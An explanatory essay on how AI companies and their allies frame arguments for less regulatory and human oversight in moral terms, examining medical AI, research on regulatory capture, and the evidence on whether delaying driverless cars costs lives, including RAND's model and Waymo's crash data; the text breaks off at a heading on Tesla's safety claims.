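# How AI developers and vendors use ethical framing to argue for less oversight

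## What does it mean to argue ethically for less oversight?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to several kinds of control: regulators review some products before sale, professionals must approve some outputs, and courts can make companies pay for harm they cause. Companies often object to these controls because of their cost, as firms in any industry do. They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a control leads to deaths, worsens medical care or helps a less careful competitor win, and that loosening it is therefore the ethical choice. Such arguments appear in medicine, in the driverless-car industry and among the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Some of the arguments may be correct, but the people who make them usually gain if others agree, and regulators have to decide how to take that into account.

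In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. His coauthors were the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health. They argue that generative AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians at five basic tasks, including diagnosis, and that a doctor who stands by to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030 and urge policymakers to rethink liability, regulation and payment. Emanuel and Baker-Butler later made the moral point more bluntly in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which he published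 in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), writing that keeping the physician involved "will produce more harm than good."

A venture capitalist and the head of a clinic that uses AI have an obvious stake in whether each AI consultation must wait for a doctor. Khosla's investment firm posted the opening of the essay on its own website. Emanuel is harder to classify, because he questions that requirement but supports a different check on these systems. Axios reported that in another 2026 JAMA article, he joined Wachter and Alon Bergman in calling for a licensing regime for autonomous clinical AI, similar to the one for doctors.

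### Oversight, ethical framing and motivated advocacy

Oversight means any outside or human check on an AI system, including review before sale, a person who approves outputs, audits, liability and law. The check at issue in the JAMA essay is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review an AI system's output before it takes effect. Someone can want less of one kind of oversight and more of another, as Emanuel does.

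Ethical framing means presenting a policy position as what safety, fairness or the saving of lives requires. It isn't suspect in itself, and both sides of the medical dispute use it. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians argue that AI should stay in a "supportive role" because this will "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm" for patients, as Advisory Board (2026) reported. The AMA represents physicians, who have a financial interest in keeping humans in the loop.

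Motivated advocacy is a narrower category, in which the speaker's interest has fixed the argument's conclusion, whether or not the speaker believes it. Advocacy is motivated if the speaker would have held the same position had the evidence come out the other way. Outsiders can rarely test this, but they can see a conflict of interest, which is a financial or other stake that could bias what a person says or finds. A share register or an employment contract can establish that the stake exists. Outsiders mostly have to infer whether it determined the person's reasoning, so critics who treat proof of the stake as proof of bias leave out a necessary inference.

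### Four things that sound alike

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest scans. It tells a regulator that patients do better when no radiologist reviews the software's reports. At least four different things could be happening.

The claim might be false, and the company might know it, because its own trial showed radiologists catching dangerous errors. The claim might be true but incomplete, because the software beat the radiologists at one hospital and the company left out a second hospital where the software did worse. The claim might be true and complete, and worth a lot of money to the company. Or the company's staff might sincerely believe a false claim because their trial was too small or counted the wrong thing.

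These cases look much the same to a regulator, because the same company makes the same claim and stands to make the same profit, but each calls for a different response. A lie calls for penalties. A selective statement calls for the missing data, since checking the company's submission line by line will turn up no errors. An honest mistake calls for a better study, and accusing the company of bad faith would be both untrue and easy to rebut. If the claim is true and complete, the regulator should consider loosening the rule, because refusing only on the grounds that the company would profit leaves patients worse off.

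Any of the four can result from motivated advocacy. An advocate who chose the conclusion in advance is sometimes right. A strong interest may also lead someone to make an honest mistake, since people tend to examine welcome results less closely than unwelcome ones.

Real disputes are less clear-cut than the example, especially because two sides can disagree over what counts as selective without either hiding anything. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts, but disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler partly over whether that advantage holds with actual patients, who may not know which of their symptoms matter. Someone who shares Wachter's doubts will think "AI outperforms doctors" is true but omits an important qualification. Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the qualification is wrong, and they cite studies of AI questioning patients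 directly.

### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the grounds for it, is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a tobacco company says that smoking causes cancer, the claim is still true. Likewise, whether a company's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers doesn't depend on whether the company profits from saying so.

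A 2019 dispute shows how quickly people move from questioning a company's motives to judging outcomes. The Technical University of Munich had accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics research center. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger said that nobody believed the initiative was sincere, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Christoph Lütge, the center's head, replied that even if a company's motives are open to question, "what counts for ethics is the outcome."

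Lütge had a stake in making this reply, and so did Metzinger in proposing a remedy. In slides presented at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) proposed putting 12.5% of the investment in AI into a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities, and so into institutions like Metzinger's own. These interests do not make the reply or the proposal wrong, since almost everyone has some stake in what they argue and we could not dismiss them all.

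Who makes an argument matters only when listeners cannot check the facts, which is often the case. Emanuel and colleagues rest much of their case on published comparisons of doctors and AI, which a reader with library access can look up. But they also report having reviewed every article on AI in medicine since January 2024, and very few readers will repeat that work, so the rest have to take their word for it. When a company describes its own unpublished safety tests, readers have to rely entirely on the company's word.

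Testimony is informative to the extent that the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, its claim is almost no evidence of either safety or danger, and the listener needs another source. How close real companies come to that extreme is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

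The pairing of a moral case with a commercial interest is much older than AI. Its best-known name comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Some American laws close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Yandle observed that Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close for a day. Regulators are content too, because the rule is easy to administer.

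Yandle came to this idea while reviewing proposed federal rules for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, starting in 1976. He assumed that costly rules were blunders and tried to teach the regulators economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. More surprisingly, some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the costly rules. Yandle concluded that businesses want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a well-designed regulation can provide all three while the public sees only a public purpose.

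The theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, but not whether the rule is good. Sunday closing laws, for example, might reduce drunkenness even as they enrich bootleggers.

A coalition of bootleggers and Baptists can also seek less regulation. Yandle noted that because a regulation relieves some people and burdens others, "reform is a burden for some and a relief for others." Those who expect relief have as much reason to look for a moral ally as the bootleggers did. An opinion writer in The Hill finds the same kind of coalition behind campaigns to deregulate, with freedom and federalism as the moral cause. Drawing on the first eighteen months of the Trump administration, Dudley observes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that companies generally favor less regulation, but that these coalitions often form to resist a particular deregulatory measure. Presumably some firms have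 come to profit from the rule it would loosen or remove.

US drug approval is a clear example of the coalition working to loosen a rule. Congress made approval slower and more expensive in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. The drug industry lobbied for reform, but critics of the law had almost no political influence until the late 1980s, according to *AIDS and the politics of drug lag* (Vogel, 1989). Then AIDS activists began to demand early access to experimental drugs, and in October 1988 they protested outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Activists wanted treatment for people who were dying, companies saw a step toward lighter regulation, and officials saw a chance to show compassion. The activists were not a front for the drug industry, but their cause helped it. *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT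 UP*, an article in The Nation, criticizes patient groups that still invoke the activists' legacy to press for further deregulation.

Yandle's scheme applies to both sides of the argument about doctors and AI. Patient safety and physicians' incomes are both reasons to keep the doctor in the loop, but if Emanuel and colleagues are right about the evidence, patient safety and AI companies' profits are both reasons to take the doctor out. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers never had to meet to support Sunday closing laws, whereas a bioethicist and an investor signed the JAMA essay together. When a company publishes its own policy position, it makes the moral case for a policy from which it also gains.

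### Ethics washing, and the case against crying it too often

Suspicion of ethical language in AI developed separately, around the ethical principles that companies and governments began publishing in the late 2010s. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents of this kind, of which 2 were from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Critics began to call the practice "ethics washing", meaning the display of ethical principles or safety work in place of binding constraints.

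Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation." The European Commission was then planning ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it didn't simply enforce those rights. He pointed out that guidelines would give a wronged person no legal recourse, and that the Commission seemed likely to make them binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough. He still proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including independent external oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law.

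Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote those guidelines. In his slides, he defines ethics washing as organizing and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He also complains in them that industry dominated the guidelines and that no non-negotiable "red lines" remained. Companies held only 23 of the 52 seats, so the charge of domination depends on what happened in the group's discussions. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti offers some evidence about those discussions in *Technology Ethics in Action*, where she relays a report that corporate members insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document." Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in a newspaper article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

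A company that argues ethically for less oversight claims that a rule itself does harm. This is easy to confuse with ethics washing, in which a company offers its principles as a substitute for law and need not criticize any particular rule. Accusing a company of ethics washing doesn't refute its claim that a rule does harm. If a review process keeps a life-saving device from patients, it does so whether or not the manufacturer has a sham ethics board.

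Regulatory capture, by contrast, is an outcome in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company that persuades an independent regulator with a good argument has not captured it. Firms can also benefit from capture without making any argument that leniency is ethical. For example, Yandle cites research by Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison, who found that the FTC was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen on the committees that supervised it.

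By 2020, accusations of ethics washing were common enough to draw a reply. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) gave the name "ethics bashing" to dismissing all moral argument because companies misuse it. Some critics, for instance, set ethics against law, as though society had to choose between them. Bietti answers that people write and interpret laws based on moral commitments, so anyone who says the law should bind a company is already making a moral argument. Other critics treat ethics as nothing more than self-interested politics, or as a narrow rival to social justice, and Bietti thinks they have let companies decide what "ethics" means.

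Bietti uses moral reasoning to conclude that most in-house ethics efforts are a façade. In the longer 2021 version, Bietti judges these efforts by whether an in-house ethicist can question what the employer requires, not by anyone's intentions, since many of the people involved mean well. An ethicist who may recommend fixing a biased facial recognition system, but may not ask whether the police should have it at all, fails that test however sincere they are. Bietti notes that outside political pressure, rather than IBM's internal ethics process, led the company to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020.

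The term has since spread well beyond specialists. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) assumes that most people now know it, and warns that criticizing AI can itself become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

Bietti's advice also applies to arguments for less oversight, which means answering them on their merits while paying attention to who makes them. Five such arguments recur in the debate over AI. Each includes a factual claim about what a control does, so evidence can support or undermine it.

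- Delay kills: while a useful AI system waits for permission, people die whom it would have saved.
- Human checking does harm: once a system is accurate enough, a person who reviews its outputs spoils more good decisions than they rescue.
- Monitoring can replace review: regulators can let a product onto the market sooner and catch its faults by collecting data on how it performs there.
- Strict rules help a rival: a law that slows careful developers hands the lead to a less careful company or country.
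- Companies' own rules suffice: developers already hold themselves to safety policies that do the work of a law and adapt faster than a law could.

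## How common are these arguments, and how do researchers measure them?

Researchers studying AI companies' political arguments have counted the justifications in news stories about AI regulation, the sources companies cite to regulators, and the words one frontier lab uses on its website. Another study looks for common themes in US Senate testimony. None of the main studies counts how often a company claims that less oversight would be safer or fairer. Together they give a rough idea of how common some of the five arguments are, but very little evidence of whether the speakers believe them.

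### Justifications in the news

The broadest count comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026. It sorts 27 mechanisms that enable companies to capture regulation into five categories. These are direct influence on policy (such as lobbying); conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee); market influence (such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule); elusion of law; and influence over knowledge and public debate, which includes ethics washing. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles, labeled the mechanisms they saw, and noted any narrative that seemed to justify them.

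Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. They also found justifying narratives in 49 articles and grouped the narratives into eleven types. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and "red tape" in 15. National interest was the third most common, and competitiveness was fourth, with 12 articles.

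The two most common narratives are economic, so the study doesn't show that moral arguments are the most common. If anything, it suggests that opponents of AI rules mostly make the same complaints as opponents of other rules. Some of the economic arguments may also be partly moral, however, since someone who says regulation stifles innovation may go on to say that the innovation would save lives.

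Only some of the five arguments have a counterpart among the eleven narratives. The national interest narrative includes talk of "the AI race" and "falling behind", which is close to the argument that strict rules help a rival. The argument that companies' own rules suffice resembles a less common narrative in favor of voluntary pledges and codes of conduct. The argument that delay kills barely appears, and the closest match is a reference to "potentially life-saving innovations", which the team classified under a rare narrative about regulation limiting freedoms and rights.

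None of the eleven matches the claim that human checking does harm or the claim that monitoring can replace review. Both arguments concern particular products, such as software that reads scans, so reporters covering an international summit have little reason to mention them. They could still be common in medical journals or in companies' letters to the FDA.

Ethics washing is one of the 27 mechanisms, but Birhane and colleagues do not discuss how often they found it. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the category they found most often was elusion of law, which covers breaking laws on, for example, privacy and copyright, and interpreting them in contentious ways.

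### What these counts depend on

The results vary a great deal between the two sets of articles:

| Found in the article | 25 articles shared by researchers | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

The researchers deliberately collected the first set from articles about regulation and capture, so its high rates are expected. The Reuters figures are a better guide to how common these arguments are, but they cover only Reuters stories about AI regulation around a few political events. The researchers began with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters stories, filtered the titles by keyword and then by hand, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181 stories. They acknowledge that the sample may be biased and that Reuters'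 reporting habits may have affected the results.

The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two readers of an article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They shared at least one label on another 44 and none on the remaining 35. Perfect agreement is a demanding standard with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but having no label in common on about a third of the articles is a poor result. The readers then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. One reader had labeled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of a government. The team later restricted that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article. Discussion can correct mistakes like this one, but a different team might have reached a different total.

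Several labels apply whether or not the company is right, which is a more basic problem for anyone interested in sincerity. "Playing victim" means complaining publicly about unfair rules, so a company with a justified complaint would get the same label as one that made its complaint up. "Government adopting industry framing" covers officials who repeat industry positions while dismissing others, including any who reached those positions independently. To identify ethics washing, a reader has to judge from a news story whether a company took meaningful action to back up its words. The four possibilities in the chest-scan example (a lie, a selective truth, an honest mistake and a complete truth) could therefore all end up in the same row of the data.

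The paper states that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", but its conclusion urges policymakers to treat the AI industry's power as an emergency. On their lab's website, Birhane and colleagues warn of a "significant threat to rule of law". In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, however, the team concedes that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

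### What companies cite to regulators

News stories show which arguments reach the public, but a regulator also needs to know what evidence supports them. US federal agencies generally have to invite and consider written comments on a proposed rule before making it final. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments and used language models to help extract and classify about 26,500 citations from them.

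The researchers tested for information capture, in which regulated firms gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit, and found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that can include anything from detailed technical reports to company blog posts.

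Tran and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they think may be a delaying tactic. The criticism is fair, although a poorly referenced claim may still be true. Besides written comments, companies also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony.

About half of the business comments cited something the company itself had produced, but businesses did not differ reliably from any other group in this respect. The team had expected businesses to cite their own material more than others did, because an earlier study of public health consultations found that pattern among food companies. Of the research works that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities.

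These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which states that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Businesses do stand out for citing their own staff's preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64% of the research businesses cited from their own staff, compared with 39% for universities. The team presents this as a lead for further study. They also warn that they may have missed some self-citation by businesses, because they could identify authors' employers more completely for research articles than for websites.

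Of 779 commenters, 38 made 54.8% of the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Individual organizations differed from each other far more than businesses as a group differed from universities or civil society organizations. The team therefore attributes the risk of information capture to a small set of organizations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, rather than to industry as a whole. If the team is right, a regulator would do better to check who produced the evidence in each submission than to discount everything from companies.

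Even heavy self-citation is weak evidence of bad faith, since a driverless-car company may be the only organization with full records of how its cars behave. The study also doesn't record whether each commenter wanted more oversight or less, or examine what each citation was used to support, both of which would matter for judging motives.

These gaps make the paper's title somewhat misleading. Its terms come from Roger Pielke, who writes about science and policy and distinguishes "issue advocates", who narrow a policymaker's options, from "honest brokers", who widen them. Tran and colleagues class businesses as advocates and civil society groups as brokers, largely because the civil society groups cite more sources of every kind. But a campaign group could cite many sources that all favor its position. The indicators also don't measure honesty, and the team acknowledges that they don't measure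 a commenter's role directly.

### Promises to the Senate

Researchers can find moral appeals in testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Leach grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, by theme. Three beliefs came up frequently among industry witnesses and then among senators: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it advance American values.

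The first and third beliefs could support the arguments that delay kills and that strict rules help a rival. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach observes that senators often left out the qualifications when they repeated industry testimony. A claim can therefore become misleading as speakers repeat it, even if none of them is lying.

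Leach argues that the promise of great benefits works to justify any harm AI does, but someone can expect huge benefits from AI and still want much more control over it. The largest estimate in the study came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who valued human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Yet Russell had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. We therefore can't infer what policy a speaker supports from their praise for the technology.

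The industry witnesses in Leach's examples argued about the form oversight should take rather than rejecting regulation outright, which makes it hard to sort witnesses into supporters and opponents. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself, and Altman asked that new laws leave room for smaller companies and researchers. The head of the company DeepMedia said that "something needs to be done" but warned against copying China's state-driven approach.

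The study has no frequency counts, so readers can't tell how much of the testimony each theme took up. Leach coded the hearings alone and chose quotations to illustrate each theme. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's list of witnesses has 21 names. Eight of these are labeled only "tech industry," and several others either have that label alongside an academic one or used to work for a technology company.

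### "Safety" and "ethics" at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words, whereas Leach read testimony for its themes. It covers 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical", and 11 of those did so only once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included such a word. In 2024, OpenAI's web articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics 7 times.

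Ethical vocabulary was more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers expect some mention of ethics and that outside coauthors encourage it. Length could also explain part of the gap, because a long paper is more likely than a short web post to include any given word.

They conclude from this that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary" and that their results reveal "significant ethics washing." The numbers support neither conclusion well. Mentions of ethics on the website never exceeded two a year before 2024, when they peaked at seven, so there was little ethics vocabulary to omit. Mentions of safety rose steeply, from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, but these are raw totals. Without knowing how much OpenAI published each year, we can't tell how much of the increase reflects a new emphasis and how much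 comes from the company writing more.

Word counts can also mislead when a word has two meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly as a technical term in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The count alone might look like evidence of an early interest in government. Wilfley and colleagues noticed the technical usage because they also examined the phrases around the word.

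An appeal to safety is a moral argument, so OpenAI's preference for "safety" over "ethics" doesn't mean that it makes fewer moral arguments. The preference also doesn't show which side the company is on, since it could invoke safety to support a law or to oppose one. Ethics washing is a charge that a company's conduct doesn't match its words, and this study measured only the words. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue that a company's ethics office is more than a symbol if it has power within the organization. To apply that test to OpenAI, researchers would need to find out whether its safety staff can delay a product that the company wants to sell.

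## Does delaying AI cost lives?

Birhane and colleagues found almost no mention in the news of the argument that delaying AI costs lives, but some prominent people have made it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that AI could fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire" (reprinted in TechRadar). He added that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented were "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

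Murder ordinarily involves an intent to kill, and a regulator who delays a product to test it is trying to prevent deaths. If good intentions are no excuse, the manifesto's accusation of murder also applies to a company that releases a deadly product too early. A second writer for Fortune made a similar point the next day, asking about the lives that AI might end. The manifesto also condemns "any deceleration", but slowing one kind of AI need not delay another, and a rule that held back a new chatbot might have no effect on self-driving cars.

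Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had made a narrower claim seven years earlier. *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016) explained why Tesla was already selling Autopilot, which could steer and brake but needed a driver's supervision. Musk wrote that "when used correctly" it was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that it would therefore be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or "some mercantile calculation of legal liability."

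Musk was discussing a company's decision to hold back its own product, not a regulator's review. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected regulators to want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving full self-driving, and he didn't object. But liability is also a form of oversight. It works by making companies afraid to sell something dangerous, so a company that dismisses this fear as mercantile weakens that oversight.

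Musk's evidence was thin. He noted that Americans suffered one road death per 89 million miles and that Autopilot would soon have covered twice that distance. A system as deadly as the average car would cause about two deaths over that many miles, but about 40% of the time it would cause one or none by luck. IPWatchdog's *The new Elon Musk master plan for Tesla reeks of overconfidence* (2016) pointed out that Musk never mentioned a Florida man who had recently died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, failed to recognize a tractor-trailer.

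A more careful version of the argument is that if a product will save lives, people die during every month of review. Nobody can identify those people, whereas the victims of a faulty product are known and often have lawyers. Regulators therefore take more blame for a bad approval than for a slow one, which may make them slower than the public interest requires. Mark Rosekind made the basic point about delay in 2016 as head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes him noting that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

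### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula shows when the argument works. Suppose a good version of a product would avert *L* deaths a year and that review delays it by *T* years. Let *p* be the chance that the product is flawed. Then, on average:

- Review costs (1 − *p*) × *L* × *T* lives.
- Review saves *p* × *q* × *H* × *D* lives.

Here *q* is the chance that review catches the flaw, *H* is the number of deaths a flawed product would cause each year, and *D* is the number of years it would stay on sale before someone withdrew it.

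Take a product that would avert 1,000 deaths a year, a six-month review and a 10% chance of a flaw. Review costs 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 450 lives. If review catches 80% of flaws, and a flawed product would kill 2,000 people a year for three years, it saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 2,000 × 3 = 480 lives. Review is worth it, but only just, and small changes can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | Lives review costs | Lives review saves |
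|---|---|---|
| As above | 450 | 480 |
| Withdrawal after 1.5 years, not 3 | 450 | 240 |
| 5% chance of a flaw, not 10% | 475 | 240 |
| 20% chance of a flaw, not 10% | 400 | 960 |
| Review takes a year, not six months | 900 | 480 |

With the other numbers fixed, the review's expected harm and benefit are equal when the chance of a flaw is about 9.4%. A company that puts the chance at 5% and a regulator who puts it at 20% will disagree about the review even if they agree on everything else. Both have to estimate the chance. The company usually knows more about its product, but it also has a reason to guess low.

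The formula assumes that a flawed product caught in review is never released, when the company might fix the flaw and go on to save lives. It omits the extra testing that companies do because they expect a review, and the products they never build because review is expensive. It also omits the effects of early release, which might help a product improve faster but might also lead to a disaster that turns the public against safer products from other companies. Finally, it counts deaths without regard to who dies, though a pedestrian killed by a flawed car never agreed to the risk.

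It also treats *L* as constant, although hardly anyone owns a new product in its first months. A delay at launch therefore leads to few deaths at first. If the delay pushes back all later growth, most of the deaths come years afterward, when many more people would have been using the product.

A government can reduce *D* without delaying anything. For example, requiring companies to report crashes doesn't keep a car off the road, but it can help a regulator find a defect sooner. In the table, halving *D* is enough to make review cause more deaths than it prevents. Anyone who wants less review because delay causes deaths therefore has a good reason to want more reporting.

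The same calculation applies to a medical device awaiting clearance, but driverless cars are a better test of the argument because police and regulators already count crashes.

### RAND's case against waiting for near-perfection

The best-known attempt to estimate how delay affects road deaths dates from 2017, when there were no large driverless fleets to study. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved.

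Allowing autonomous vehicles on the road sooner saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the difference as thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. These long-run gains depend partly on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. If they could improve as quickly in simulation and private testing, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

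Kalra and Groves assumed cars that were already 10% safer, which means setting *p* at zero in the formula. In reality, somebody has to find out whether a given car is 10% safer, and deaths are too rare to settle that quickly. At one death per 89 million miles, a fleet would have to drive more than 20 billion miles before its death count could reliably show a 10% improvement. Regulators who adopted the permissive policy would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and track tests instead. The RAND model is a good argument against demanding near-perfect cars, but it doesn't cover how much checking a merely better car needs.

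### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and its record is the best evidence so far that delay can cost lives. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

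| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

The gains vary by crash type and city. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

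Waymo's newest peer-reviewed paper, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and reaches similar results. Waymo reports that injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. It used the same methods for the 271-million-mile figures, which cover almost five times the distance. Waymo's staff wrote the research, so peer review checks their methods but doesn't independently measure the results. However, Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, and outsiders can match that list to federal records.

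Waymo compares its cars with all passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeway driving and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% not reported to the police. This adjustment makes the reported reduction larger, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

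The comparison with average human drivers is a harder problem, because they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. A Waymo ride prevents less harm than the table suggests if the passenger would otherwise have hired a sober driver with a newer car, and more if the passenger would have driven home drunk. Waymo acknowledges that it has no public data for comparing itself with taxis or human ride-hailing drivers.

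Analysts have also raised the concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The journalist David Zipper titled a January 2026 Bloomberg article "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers." Death rates are particularly hard to compare precisely because, at the national rate Musk quoted, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to only about three deaths. Crash rates also exclude some kinds of harm. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited a report that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

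These are reasons not to extend Waymo's results to snow, rural roads or other companies' cars, but they don't account for the results. The reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo's benchmark overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold. Waymo's cars had about 3 of the most serious crashes, compared with an expected 58.

Waymo made stronger safety claims in a September 2026 announcement than it makes on its methods page. In the announcement, it called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It reached that number by estimating how many crashes had been prevented and assuming one injured person per crash. On the methods page, the company concedes that no perfect comparison exists and that crash reductions alone do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough".

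We can roughly estimate the harm of a delay from Waymo's figures. When its fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, and said that some medical professionals consider such a record a public health breakthrough. At that scale, grounding the fleet for six months would mean about 23 more serious-injury crashes. That harm is real, and it would grow if the delay also held back the fleet's expansion, but it is far smaller than the tens of thousands of lives cited in some of the industry's claims.

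### Tesla's safety claims

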